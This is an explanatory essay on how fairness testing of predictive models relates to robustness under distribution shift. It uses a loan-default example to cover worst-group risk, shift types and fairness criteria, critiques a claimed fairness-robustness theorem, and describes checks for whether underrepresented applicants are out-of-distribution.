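# When fairness testing and robustness to distribution shift are the same problem

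## Background: groups, shifts and the two kinds of test

Fairness tests and robustness tests both check a predictive model, such as one that estimates whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a patient has pneumonia. A fairness test compares how well the model works for different groups of people. A robustness test checks whether the model still works on data that differ from its training data, such as data from a later year or another hospital. Mostly different researchers have worked on the two, but the problems overlap when a group makes up only a small part of the training data. Bad results for that group are a fairness problem, and a robustness tester would also expect them because the model learned from few of its members.

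### A lender with few short credit histories

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans, including which ones ended in default. It made 9,500 of the loans to people with long credit histories and 500, or 5%, to people with short ones. The lender uses these records to train a model that takes an applicant's file (income, debts, years of credit history) and returns a probability of default. It then refuses anyone whose probability is above a cut-off. X denotes the inputs in the file and Y denotes the outcome, with Y = 1 for default. A group is any set of people who share one or more attributes, such as an age band, a sex or a race. In this example, the groups are people with long credit histories and people with short ones.

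The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) reports that 7 million US adults have no credit record and another 25 million have files too thin to yield a score, together about 12% of all adults. The size of this group is hard to estimate. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, had to cut its 2015 estimate of adults without a record roughly in half.

The lender's records are a sample from a training distribution, meaning the whole population of loans of that kind, with the frequency of each. The test distribution is the population that the model meets afterwards. Both are mixtures of groups. If P_long and P_short are the distributions of loans to the two groups, then

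P_train = 0.95 P_long + 0.05 P_short,

and with any number of groups P_train = Σ q_g P_g, where q_g is the share of group g and the shares sum to 1. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for studying real shifts, use the same notation.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad each prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. A lender would rather measure loss in money. *Classification*, a chapter in an online textbook on fair machine learning, assumes for illustration that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. The risk is the average loss over a distribution. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data.

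With the simple loss, the lender's model might give these (invented) results on another 10,000 past loans of the same kind, which the lender kept out of training:

| | Long histories | Short histories | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Defaults | 950 | 100 | 1,050 |
| Defaulters above the cut-off | 570 | 60 | 630 |
| Repayers above the cut-off | 285 | 30 | 315 |
| Wrong decisions | 665 (7%) | 70 (14%) | 735 (7.35%) |

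The model is wrong twice as often about people with short histories, but the overall error of 7.35% barely reflects this. Overall risk weights each group's risk by its share of the mixture, so R = 0.95 R_long + 0.05 R_short, and one percentage point of error in the large group counts for as much as nineteen in the small one. Suppose a second model has an error of 8% for short histories and 7.5% for long ones. Most people would call it the better model, but its average error is 7.53%, so a lender who trains by ERM will choose the first. Someone who cares about the small group would look at worst-group risk, the average loss in the group where that loss is highest. This is also the average loss under the least favourable change in the groups' shares.

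Real gaps can be much wider. Koh and colleagues trained a model by ERM to recognise toxic online comments. Its accuracy was 92.2% on average and 56.0% in the demographic group where it did worst.

Small numbers are only part of the problem, at least in credit. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit reports for 50 million US consumers to mortgage and demographic data. A widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants, as measured by the area under the curve (the chance that a score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer). Neither fitting a separate model for each group nor giving the disadvantaged group extra weight closed much of the gap, which suggests that the cause was not only that the scoring model gave these applicants too little weight. About half of the gap came from what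 was in the files, including how few loans and how few years they covered. A person with a short credit history is thus hard to score both because the lender has few such people to learn from and because it knows little about each of them.

### How the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions. Correcting for it requires an assumption about what stays the same, so researchers classify shifts by which part of the distribution is unchanged.

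Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes, but the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X), does not. Suppose the lender advertises at universities and gets many more applicants with low incomes, but an applicant with a given file is as likely to default as before. Similarly, when a hospital cancels elective operations, the remaining patients are sicker on average, but a patient with given vital signs is as likely as before to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

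Actual cases are seldom this easy to classify. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21% when COVID-19 arrived, and one of the health systems switched the alerts off. Cancelled surgery and sicker patients could explain the higher share. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients. The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their figures whether P(Y | X) had changed as well.

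Label shift is the reverse case ("label" is another word for the outcome). P(Y) changes, but P(X | Y), what each kind of case looks like, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still used in January during an outbreak. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but the same X-ray implies a higher chance of pneumonia in January. If the true rate in January is 5%, the odds of pneumonia before anyone looks at the image are about 53 times the August odds. By Bayes' rule, an image that correctly meant a 2% chance in August then means a 52% chance in January.

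In credit, label shift would be a recession that doubles the default rate while the new defaulters' files look just like those of earlier defaulters. That assumption is less plausible here. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms, but heavy debt is more a cause of default than a symptom of it.

The outcome given the inputs can also shift, which many authors call concept shift. Here P(Y | X) changes even if the inputs don't, so a model can't learn the new relationship from old data. If a lender starts recording a default at 60 days late instead of 90, for example, the same files will go with more defaults. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a hazy pattern on a chest X-ray that doctors would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before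 2020 but might label COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

Subpopulation shift is the kind of shift most directly tied to fairness. The group shares q_g change, while the distribution within each group, P_g, stays the same. If borrowers with short credit histories go from 5% to 30% of a lender's loans, the overall error rate rises from 7.35% to 0.7 × 7% + 0.3 × 14% = 9.1%, even though the model's error rate within each group is unchanged. The same shift occurs when a hospital model moves from a town of young families to one with mostly pensioners, provided that patients of a given age are alike in both places.

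How subpopulation shift relates to the other types of shift depends on whether the lender's inputs determine a person's group. Years of credit history are an input, so a change in the shares of people with short and long histories is a covariate shift. Race is different, because US lenders may not use it as an input. Suppose that among people with identical files, 10% of group A and 20% of group B default. If there are nine As for every B, the default rate for that file is 11%, and if there are equal numbers, it is 15%. The change in shares has changed P(Y | X), so a tester who sees only X and Y would take it for concept shift.

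### Three criteria of fairness

Fairness researchers have proposed dozens of criteria, but three cover most of what they test. Stating them requires a definition of "positive", and *Classification* warns that credit work often reverses the term's meaning. Here a positive is a predicted default, so a false positive is a person who is refused a loan but would have repaid it, and a false negative is a person who is granted a loan and defaults.

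Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. The lender's model fails this test because 91% of people with long histories fall below the cut-off and get a loan, against 82% of people with short ones. The usual complaint about the criterion is that it doesn't take repayment into account. A lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, add that it may lead to more defaults in the group it is meant to protect.

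Equalized odds requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates, so that among people with the same actual outcome, the prediction doesn't depend on group. The model catches 60% of defaulters in both groups. But it would lead the lender to refuse 7.5% of good payers with short histories and only 3.3% of those with long ones, so it fails this criterion too. The advantage of equalized odds is that it shows whom the model's mistakes harm.

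Calibration within groups means that predicted probabilities match actual rates in each group. For example, of the people in each group given a 20% chance of default, 20% should default. A given score then means the same thing in every group. Ordinary training often achieves this roughly, as long as the inputs reveal the group, so a lender who reports good calibration may not have done much for fairness.

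When base rates differ (here 10% of long-history borrowers default and 20% of short-history ones), a model that makes any mistakes generally cannot meet all three criteria. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score calibrated within each group cannot also have the same average for defaulters in both groups and the same average for repayers in both groups.

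The lender's table shows the conflict at work, by way of an identity from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV is the share of people above the cut-off who default. In the table, both groups have a PPV of two thirds and an FNR of 40%. Given each group's base rate, the FPR must therefore be 0.111 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3.3% for long histories and 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 7.5% for short ones.

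The conflict arises only when both criteria apply to the same thing, either the score or the yes/no decision. A lender can keep a calibrated score and still equalize the error rates of its decisions if it sets a different cut-off for each group and sometimes decides at random, though many people object to group-specific cut-offs. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) stresses that a score can also be calibrated in both groups and rank borrowers equally well in both.

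### Two testers, one model

A fairness tester usually takes the finished model as given. She draws a test sample from the same population as the training data and records each person's group, the decision and the outcome. She then chooses a criterion and measures the fairness gap, which is the difference between groups on that criterion. Hurlin and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. For equalized odds, the tester separates borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted, counts decisions by group within each set, compares the counts with those expected if group made no difference, and combines the discrepancies into a chi-squared statistic.

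Unfairness is hard to detect in small groups. With 2,000 test loans at the lender's rates, only 80 are to repayers with short histories. About three of them would be above the cut-off if group made no difference, but six are. The test statistic is 3.9, below the 6.0 needed to reject fairness at the usual 5% level, even though the model puts repayers with short histories above the cut-off more than twice as often as other repayers. With the full 10,000 loans, the statistic is 19.5 and the test rejects fairness. Even a larger sample would not show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, because the lender knows how a loan turned out only for people it lent to.

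A robustness tester measures the same model's performance in-distribution (ID), on fresh data from the training distribution, and then out-of-distribution (OOD), for example on loans from a later year or from a region where the lender has never worked. The result is the drop between the two, often reported as a single average. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* did this with a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Per 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from its training period. Those figures don't show whether the eight extra mistakes fell evenly on old and young patients, and a fairness test on data from a single period would not have shown that the model was getting worse over time.

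The two fields developed separately. Fairness criteria go back to research on educational tests in the 1960s and 70s. They drew public attention in 2016, when ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones, and its maker answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both. Work on shift began in statistics and econometrics, with the problem of samples that do not represent the population. In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed the standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training examples that are more common in the test distribution. Each field tended to hold fixed what the other varied. Fairness methods typically assumed that training and test data share a distribution, according to the survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024),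 while many robustness benchmarks changed the colours of digits or the backgrounds of photographs. As late as 2022, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt reported in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* that they could find no large study comparing fairness methods with robustness methods such as Group DRO, which trains for the worst-off group, even though both kinds aim at small gaps and a good result for the worst group. Work connecting the two fields has since increased. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) observe that fairness measures can vary sharply from one sample to the next and are especially brittle under shift, and they propose auditing a model against a range of plausible test distributions instead of one.

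## When a fairness test and a robustness test measure the same thing

Worst-group risk is a fairness measure and a robustness measure at once, and the proof is short. If R_g is the risk in group g and q_g is the group's share, the average risk under subpopulation shift is

R(q) = Σ q_g R_g.

This is a weighted average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when everyone belongs to that group. Therefore

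max_q R(q) = max_g R_g.

A robustness tester who is worried about a change in the groups' shares looks for the worst average result over all possible mixtures of the groups. This equals the result for the worst-off group, which a fairness tester finds by measuring each group separately. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) explain this in terms of optimization in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, which applied Group DRO to large neural networks. Average risk is linear in the shares, so it reaches its maximum when the worst-off group has a share of 1.

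Suppose a lender's model is wrong about 5% of people with long credit histories and 30% of people with short ones (a wider gap than in the earlier example). If 95% of applicants have long histories and 5% have short ones, the average error is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%. With an even mix, it is 17.5%. If the lender moves into a market where every applicant has a short history, the average error is 30%, the highest any mix of the two groups can produce.

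*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) proves that, with two groups, the change in average error equals the change in the small group's share times the fairness gap. When the gap is 25 points and the small group's share grows from 5% to 50%, an average error of 6.25% rises by 0.45 × 25 = 11.25 points, to 17.5%. With more groups, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups limits how much the average error can change. If there is no gap, the average error is the same for every mixture of groups.

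The two testers may still disagree about which mixtures matter. A lender who is sure that short histories will never exceed 30% of applicants faces a worst average error rate of 12.5% rather than 30%. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, allow for this by training for the worst mixture within whatever set the developer thinks possible. Their method was meant for models that learn from data on many people's phones, where the developer doesn't know whose phones will dominate later use, and they present good results on every mixture as a kind of fairness. But an applicant with a short history faces an error rate of 30% however many similar people apply, so the relevant test for her is the one on her group alone, which Gardner and colleagues describe as an extreme case of subgroup shift.

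The two tests may also define groups differently. Robustness researchers often define groups by outcome as well as by attribute. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, the model must recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The lender would have four groups, since repayers and defaulters can each have long or short histories. The error rates of these groups are the false-positive and false-negative rates that equalized odds compares. Even so, the two tests can point to different people. In the table of 10,000 loans above, the worst-group risk is the 40% error rate among defaulters. That rate is the same for long and short histories, so the only violation of equalized odds is among repayers.

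### Equal risks and low risks

Many fairness tests report only the gap, and this is where the overlap with robustness ends. Here are the lender's model and two alternatives:

| | Error, long histories | Error, short histories | Average at 95/5 | Gap | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 30% | 6.25% | 25 points | 30% |
| Long-history error raised | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% |
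| Both errors lowered | 1% | 28% | 2.35% | 27 points | 28% |

The second model has no gap, but it is worse for people with long histories and no better for anyone else. The third is better for everybody and has the widest gap. A tester who ranks the models by gap would put them in exactly the wrong order, assuming people want a lender to make fewer mistakes.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the change from the first model to the second "levelling down", which means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. They object to losses that bring no gain to the disadvantaged people whom the fairness test should protect, and argue that such losses are hard to defend in medicine, where an accurate diagnosis is valuable in itself. They consider possible defences, such as the value of equality for its own sake or the hope of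 wider social change, but conclude that developers rarely collect the evidence these would need.

Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, which requires a certain level of performance in every group. By the identity above, this is also a robustness guarantee, provided the rate is a risk. If no group's error exceeds 20%, the average error cannot exceed 20% under any mixture of the groups.

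Making a model worse for the better-served group isn't always levelling down, because it sometimes makes the model better for the other group. An example adapted from a proof by Mohri and colleagues has two groups of equal size. Everyone in the first group repays, and half of the second group does. All the credit files are identical, so the model must give everyone the same probability of repayment. Ordinary training settles on 75%, the overall rate. The log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome) is then 0.29 in the first group and 0.84 in the second. The probability with the lowest worst-group loss is 50%, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69. The first group's loss rises by much more than the second group's falls. More data wouldn't remove the conflict, since the example already assumes that the lender knows both groups' repayment rates exactly.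 Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much priority the worst-off group should have.

Whether requiring equal group risks improves accuracy also depends on who will apply. According to a theorem in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020), imposing this requirement during training can either raise or lower the average risk in the target population. Suppose it changes the lender's error rates from 5% and 30% to 20% for both groups. The average error is then 20% whatever the mix of applicants, which is lower than the original model's average only if people with short histories make up more than 60% of applicants. The levelled-down model, with a 30% error rate for both groups, never has a lower average error than the original.

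### Why demographic parity is different

Demographic parity compares decisions across groups without using outcomes, so it does not measure risk, which compares predictions with outcomes. At the default rates in the earlier table, a perfect model would approve 90% of people with long histories and 80% of people with short ones, so it would fail demographic parity despite having zero risk in both groups. A lender who tossed a coin for each applicant would pass, because both groups would have the same chance of approval.

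A tester could treat refusal as the loss. The identity would still hold, because it holds for any average, but the model that approves everybody would have the lowest worst-case "risk".

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) prove in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that a model satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall approval rate stays constant as the groups' shares change. The lender in the earlier table fails this test, and its overall approval rate falls from 90.55% with the current mix of applicants to 86.5% with an even mix and 82% if all applicants have short histories. Demographic parity would keep this rate constant but wouldn't determine its level. A lender that refused 90% of applicants from each group would satisfy it, with an overall approval rate of 10% for any mix.

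For this reason, Taturyan and colleagues' training method also keeps the rate close to a chosen target. They tested it on a US population survey by training models to predict who has a high income in California, then applying them to 11 other states. Models trained with ordinary parity constraints predicted fewer high incomes in states with a larger share of White residents. The new method's rate stayed closest to the target, though it still varied slightly with that share. The proof assumes that only the groups' shares change, and the states didn't fit that assumption exactly.

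### Fairness as performance in a population without the bias

All of this concerns populations that contain the same groups in different proportions. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) make a much broader proposal, which also covers demographic parity. They would treat any fairness problem as a shift from the biased training data to a population without the bias, even if no such population exists. An expert first maps the causal paths by which group membership affects the data, then marks each as fair or unfair. The fairest model is the one that would perform best if the unfair paths were removed.

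They work with medical images. Some features of an image come from the disease, and others reveal the patient's group, such as traces of a particular hospital's scanner. Call these X_Z and X_A. By their definition, data are unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label once the disease features are known:

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z).

Three kinds of causal path can break this equality. Each has a fair and an unfair version, as Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, showed with these examples:

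| Mechanism | What differs between groups | Fair example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the same disease looks | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | Local referral rules send patients in some places for ultrasound at a different stage of disease |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in old people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts the disease rates recorded for different races |
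| Annotation | How the same case gets its label | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software that turns radiology reports into labels makes more mistakes in one language than in another |

The right remedy depends on the mechanism and on whether the difference is fair. If it is fair, ordinary training is probably appropriate, and giving the model the patient's age or sex may help. Forcing the model to ignore age would throw away useful information about Alzheimer's disease. Unfair differences in prevalence are the easiest to repair, by rebalancing the data or collecting more. For unfair differences in presentation, Jones and colleagues doubt that anything short of better data works in general. With unfair annotation, the labels in the test set are wrong too, so a developer may have to relabel the data before measuring the problem.

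The proposal also gives a reason for choosing one fairness criterion over another. If every path is fair, the target population is the same as the training population, so it makes sense to compare error rates there. If disease rates differ between groups only because of unequal access to clinics, the target population has equal rates, and a perfect model would diagnose the disease equally often in each group. Demographic parity is then a sign of good performance in that population, though a model that diagnosed people at random would also satisfy it.

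Jones and colleagues call their main objection to all-purpose fairness methods "no fair lunch", after the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method is best for every problem. No model can be perfect in every possible target population, and the training data don't show which target is the right one. Suppose that in a clinic's records, 10% of suspicious skin lesions in group A are malignant and 20% in group B. The difference could be biological. It could also arise because people in group B have trouble getting an appointment and come only when a lesion looks serious, while the true rate in both groups is 10%. Take a lesion whose appearance is four times as likely if it is malignant as if it is harmless. By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned the clinic's rates gives it a 31% chance of being malignant in group A and a 50% chance in group B. Both figures are right if the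 difference is biological, but if it comes from unequal access, the model will over-diagnose group B once everyone can get an appointment. More records from the same clinic would not show which explanation is correct, though a survey of people who never reached the clinic might.

Such facts can settle which paths exist, but not always which ones are unfair. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which the model will be used and asking whether the path would still be there. They call this guide simplistic, and a credit example shows why. Suppose past discrimination has left one group with less wealth, so that its members default more often after losing a job. The difference will still exist next year, and a lender who predicts it will be right. People who think borrowers shouldn't be disadvantaged by that history would mark the path as unfair, while people who think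 a lender's model should simply estimate repayment would mark it as fair. They could agree on every fact about the borrowers and draw the same causal diagram. Jones and colleagues leave room for this disagreement by asking whether a medical ethicist would accept the use of the information, but their framework can't determine what the ethicist should decide.

A tester can estimate worst-group risk from data she has, but she can't sample a hypothetical unbiased population, so she has to assume how the bias arose and work backwards from the biased data. Blum and Stangl did this for a simple theoretical case, which *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) summarizes. They began with an unbiased population, then removed members of one group and corrupted some labels by a known rule. Under certain conditions, the best classifier that satisfied a fairness constraint on the biased data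 was also the best one for the original population. This is good evidence that a fairness constraint can undo a shift. But they also assumed that the best classifier for the original population was perfectly fair, which a real lender doesn't know to be true.

In *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) want anyone who claims a model is fair to answer the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?" rather than try to agree on one ideal population. Each interested party, such as a regulator or a campaign group, would collect real cases that matter to it and set a pass mark. A model is fair with respect to a collection of these tests if it passes them all. If the tests measure error and share one pass mark, this is the same as requiring worst-group risk to meet that mark, with the parties'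 test sets as the groups. Complaints about unequal outcomes are harder to express this way. For example, Amazon's same-day delivery reached White residents twice as often as Black residents, and a tester needs at least two datasets to see this. The approach makes the moral disagreement explicit, which seems right, but outsiders need access to the model. Lopez-Paz and colleagues ask who would be able to query a bank's lending system.

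### Does equal dependence on group mean equal accuracy?

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, claims a tighter link between fairness and robustness. He measures bias by the conditional mutual information I(Ŷ; A | Y), which is how much a person's attribute A tells us about the model's prediction Ŷ once we know the true outcome Y. It is zero exactly when the model satisfies equalized odds. According to his theorem, if the same model's bias on two datasets differs by at most ε, then its worst-group accuracy differs by at most a constant times √ε/η. Each group is a combination of attribute and outcome, and η measures how much the inputs in the two datasets overlap for a given outcome. If the theorem were true, developers could use a measure of unfairness on one problem to predict worst-group accuracy on another, and could borrow methods from one for the other.

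The proof goes wrong at its first step. Mehta cites Fano's inequality for the claim that worst-group error is at most (H(Y | A) + I(Ŷ; A | Y)) / log 2, where H(Y | A) is the uncertainty about the outcome once the group is known. But Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on error, as *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) explains. If a prediction leaves a lot of uncertainty about the outcome, the error rate must be at least a certain size. Upper bounds do exist, and *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) traces them back to Kovalevskij in 1965, but they can't make this step valid because the claimed inequality is false. Suppose 1% of borrowers in each group default and the lender approves everyone. The prediction never varies, so the bias term I(Ŷ; A | Y) is zero. H(Y | A) / log 2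 is about 0.08, so worst-group error should be at most about 8%. But the model misses every defaulter, so the error among defaulters is 100%.

The theorem's proof is faulty, and a counterexample shows that the theorem is also false. Suppose every credit file is either tidy or messy, and a model predicts repayment for tidy files and default for messy ones. In the first dataset, 95% of repayers have tidy files and 95% of defaulters have messy ones. In the second, both figures are 60%. In both datasets, a coin toss decides each person's group, so group is unrelated to the model's errors. The bias is zero in both datasets and ε is zero, so the theorem implies that worst-group accuracy should be identical, but it is 95% in the first and 60% in the second. The overlap condition doesn't exclude this example, because the overlap is 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65, well above the level of about 0.2 below which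 Mehta expects the equivalence to fail.

Mehta also reports experiments on six pairs of datasets, in which the predicted differences in worst-group accuracy came within one percentage point of the observed ones. These experiments only weakly support the theorem. One pair is celebrity photographs and census income records, which have no inputs in common, so the theorem doesn't apply. Mehta lists an observed difference of 3.7 points for that pair, but his results for ordinary training show a difference of 24 points, with worst-group accuracies of 47.2% on the photographs and 71.2% on the census records. The 3.7-point figure may come from a different training method.

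To calculate worst-group risk from a gap, a tester also needs to know how high the errors are overall. With two groups, worst-group risk is the average risk plus the gap times the better-served group's share. For the lender with error rates of 5% and 30%, that is 6.25% + 0.95 × 25% = 30%.

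## Checking whether underrepresented applicants are out-of-distribution

A lender whose model is often wrong about people with short credit histories needs to know why before trying to fix it, because "underrepresented" can describe several problems with different remedies. The lender may have made few loans to such people, in which case it needs more examples. It may have made plenty, but their files contain too little to separate those who will repay from those who won't, in which case it needs more information about each person. Or it may always have refused them, so it has never seen whether they would repay. It must then either lend to some of them or assume something about how they would have repaid.

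### When rare becomes out-of-distribution

If a group makes up a share p of the training data, then for any set of inputs x,

P_train(x) = p P_group(x) + (1 − p) P_rest(x) ≥ p P_group(x),

and therefore P_group(x) / P_train(x) ≤ 1/p.

People with short histories account for 5% of the lender's loans, so no profile can be more than 20 times as common among them as in the training data overall. They are not wholly out-of-distribution, because any profile that occurs among them also occurs in the training distribution. The limit rises to 100 times for a group with 1% of the loans and to 10,000 times for a group with 0.01%. If the lender has never funded a group, its share is zero and there is no limit.

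The inequality also limits the group's average loss to 1/p times the overall average loss, but this is a weak guarantee. With an overall error of 7.35%, it implies only that the error for short histories is at most 147%.

A density ratio doesn't show whether there are enough examples, either. Suppose 10 of the lender's 500 borrowers with short histories are recent immigrants with a high income and a single credit card, and nobody with a long history has a similar file. The ratio for this profile is 20, and it would also be 20 if 200 of the 500 shared it. If the true default rate is 20%, an estimate of it has a standard error of about 13 percentage points with 10 loans and 3 with 200. There is an 11% chance that none of the 10 defaulted, and a flexible model could then learn that such people never default. The model may still do well on them if income and debt predict repayment in the same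 way for everyone, since it can learn that relationship from the other 9,990 loans.

### Five checks, from cheap to expensive

A tester can start by training a classifier to tell the group from everyone else, using the credit model's own inputs. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that a training case with inputs x belongs to the group, Bayes' rule gives the density ratio directly:

P_group(x) / P_train(x) = c(x) / p.

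If the classifier gives an applicant a 5% chance of having a short history, her ratio is 1, meaning that files like hers are as common in the group as in the data as a whole. At 50% the ratio is 10, and at 100% it reaches its limit of 20. The tester has to leave out years of credit history and anything that nearly duplicates it, because the classifier could otherwise identify the group perfectly from the variable that defines it. Differences in record-keeping can also make groups easy to separate. *Hidden Tails* (2026) points out that the public files of LendingClub, a US online lender, give a credit score for rejected applicants but the midpoint of a score range for borrowers, so a classifier could separate the two by the rounding alone. Even a real difference in inputs doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, and a group whose inputs look like everyone else's may still default for different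 reasons.

The tester can next measure the distance from each applicant to the nearest training cases, say the tenth nearest, and compare it with the same distance for new applicants with long credit histories. Large distances mean that the model is extrapolating. This check can identify individuals, but its results depend on how the tester scales the inputs and on whether the unusual inputs are related to repayment. It can also miss applicants with thin files, because many developers replace a missing number with the median, which puts someone the lender knows almost nothing about in the middle of the data. *Hidden Tails* adds a flag for each missing value, and the distance should include these flags.

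Automatic outlier detectors can themselves treat groups unequally, so a tester needs to check the detector on each group too. *FairOD* (2020) warns that detectors flag members of minorities for being statistically rare, even where minority status is unrelated to the fraud or crime the detector is meant to find. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) adds that if the abnormal examples used in training include more men than women, the detector may draw looser boundaries for men.

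A two-sample test checks whether the group as a whole differs from the rest by more than chance. The tester usually runs it on the model's representations, the numbers it computes internally before its final prediction, to exclude differences that the model doesn't use. One common statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares averages of many functions of the two samples. The tester shuffles the group labels repeatedly to see how large the statistic gets by chance. The result depends heavily on sample size. With 500 short-history borrowers and 9,500 others, an ordinary test of means on a single input can detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, which may not matter at all. With the 10 immigrants, the difference would have to exceed six tenths. A model that has learned little about a group may also represent its members much like everyone else, and the test will then detect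 no difference.

None of this measures errors, but the tester can do so by drawing a learning curve. This means training the model on the 9,500 long-history loans plus 50, 100, 200 and then 400 short-history ones, and each time measuring the error on short-history borrowers left out of training. If the error is still falling at 400, more examples should help. If it has levelled off, they probably won't, at least with the present inputs and model. With only 100 test borrowers, a 14% error rate has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a real improvement from 16% to 14% would be too small to detect reliably. Rotating the test set until all 500 short-history borrowers have been tested cuts the standard error to roughly 1.6 points. The curve predicts only the value of adding more borrowers like those the lender has already chosen to fund.

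A flat curve could mean that the files lack information, or that a model fitted mostly to other people gives the group too little weight. Training a model on the group alone helps to distinguish these explanations. If it beats the shared model on the group's own test cases, the shared model was fitting the wrong pattern for the group. If it does worse, the group was benefiting from other people's data. A tie is ambiguous because the smaller sample may offset the benefit of a better-suited pattern. To estimate the effect of the smaller sample, the tester can train a model for the larger group on equally few cases and measure how much accuracy it loses.

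### Blattner and Nelson: a gap that more examples would not close

Blattner and Nelson made this last comparison with far more data than most lenders have. They tested VantageScore 3.0 using TransUnion credit reports for 2009 to 2017. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and defined low income as the bottom quarter of estimated income.

They also needed outcomes for people whose mortgage applications had been rejected, so they used those people's other debts, counting as a defaulter anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years. Across all types of credit, including mortgages, 36% of rejected applicants fell that far behind, compared with 10% of accepted ones. Among accepted applicants, for whom both kinds of default are visible, 42% of those who defaulted on other debts also fell behind on the mortgage, compared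 with 4% of the rest. Default on other debts is therefore a useful proxy, though it missed 65% of the people who fell behind on their mortgages.

The table gives their main results. AUC is the area under the curve. R² measures how closely the odds of default follow the score. XGBoost combines many decision trees.

| | Higher income | Low income | Non-minority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score, AUC | 0.868 | 0.787 | 0.863 | 0.805 |
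| Credit score, R² | 0.951 | 0.803 | 0.790 | 0.652 |
| XGBoost, one model for all, AUC | 0.891 | 0.814 | 0.887 | 0.840 |
| XGBoost, separate models, AUC | 0.888 | 0.814 | 0.887 | 0.839 |
| XGBoost, groups weighted equally, AUC | 0.888 | 0.812 | 0.886 | 0.840 |
| Mortgage approval rate | 53.5% | 35.7% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Estimated approval rate with equally precise scores | 53.5% | 36.5% | 54.5% | 45.4% |

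Measured by R², the credit score's gaps are wider than by AUC: 16% for low-income applicants and 18% for minority ones. Blattner and Nelson then split the error in a predicted default probability into three parts. Write f(X) for the shared model's prediction from the present credit file X, f_g(X) for the best prediction for group g from the same file, f̄_g(X̄) for the best prediction from an ideal file X̄, and θ for the person's true probability of default. Then

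f(X) − θ = [f(X) − f_g(X)] + [f_g(X) − f̄_g(X̄)] + [f̄_g(X̄) − θ].

The term in the first bracket is approximation error, which a better-fitted model could remove. The next is data error, which comes from information missing from the file. The last is irreducible error, the uncertainty that would remain even with an ideal file.

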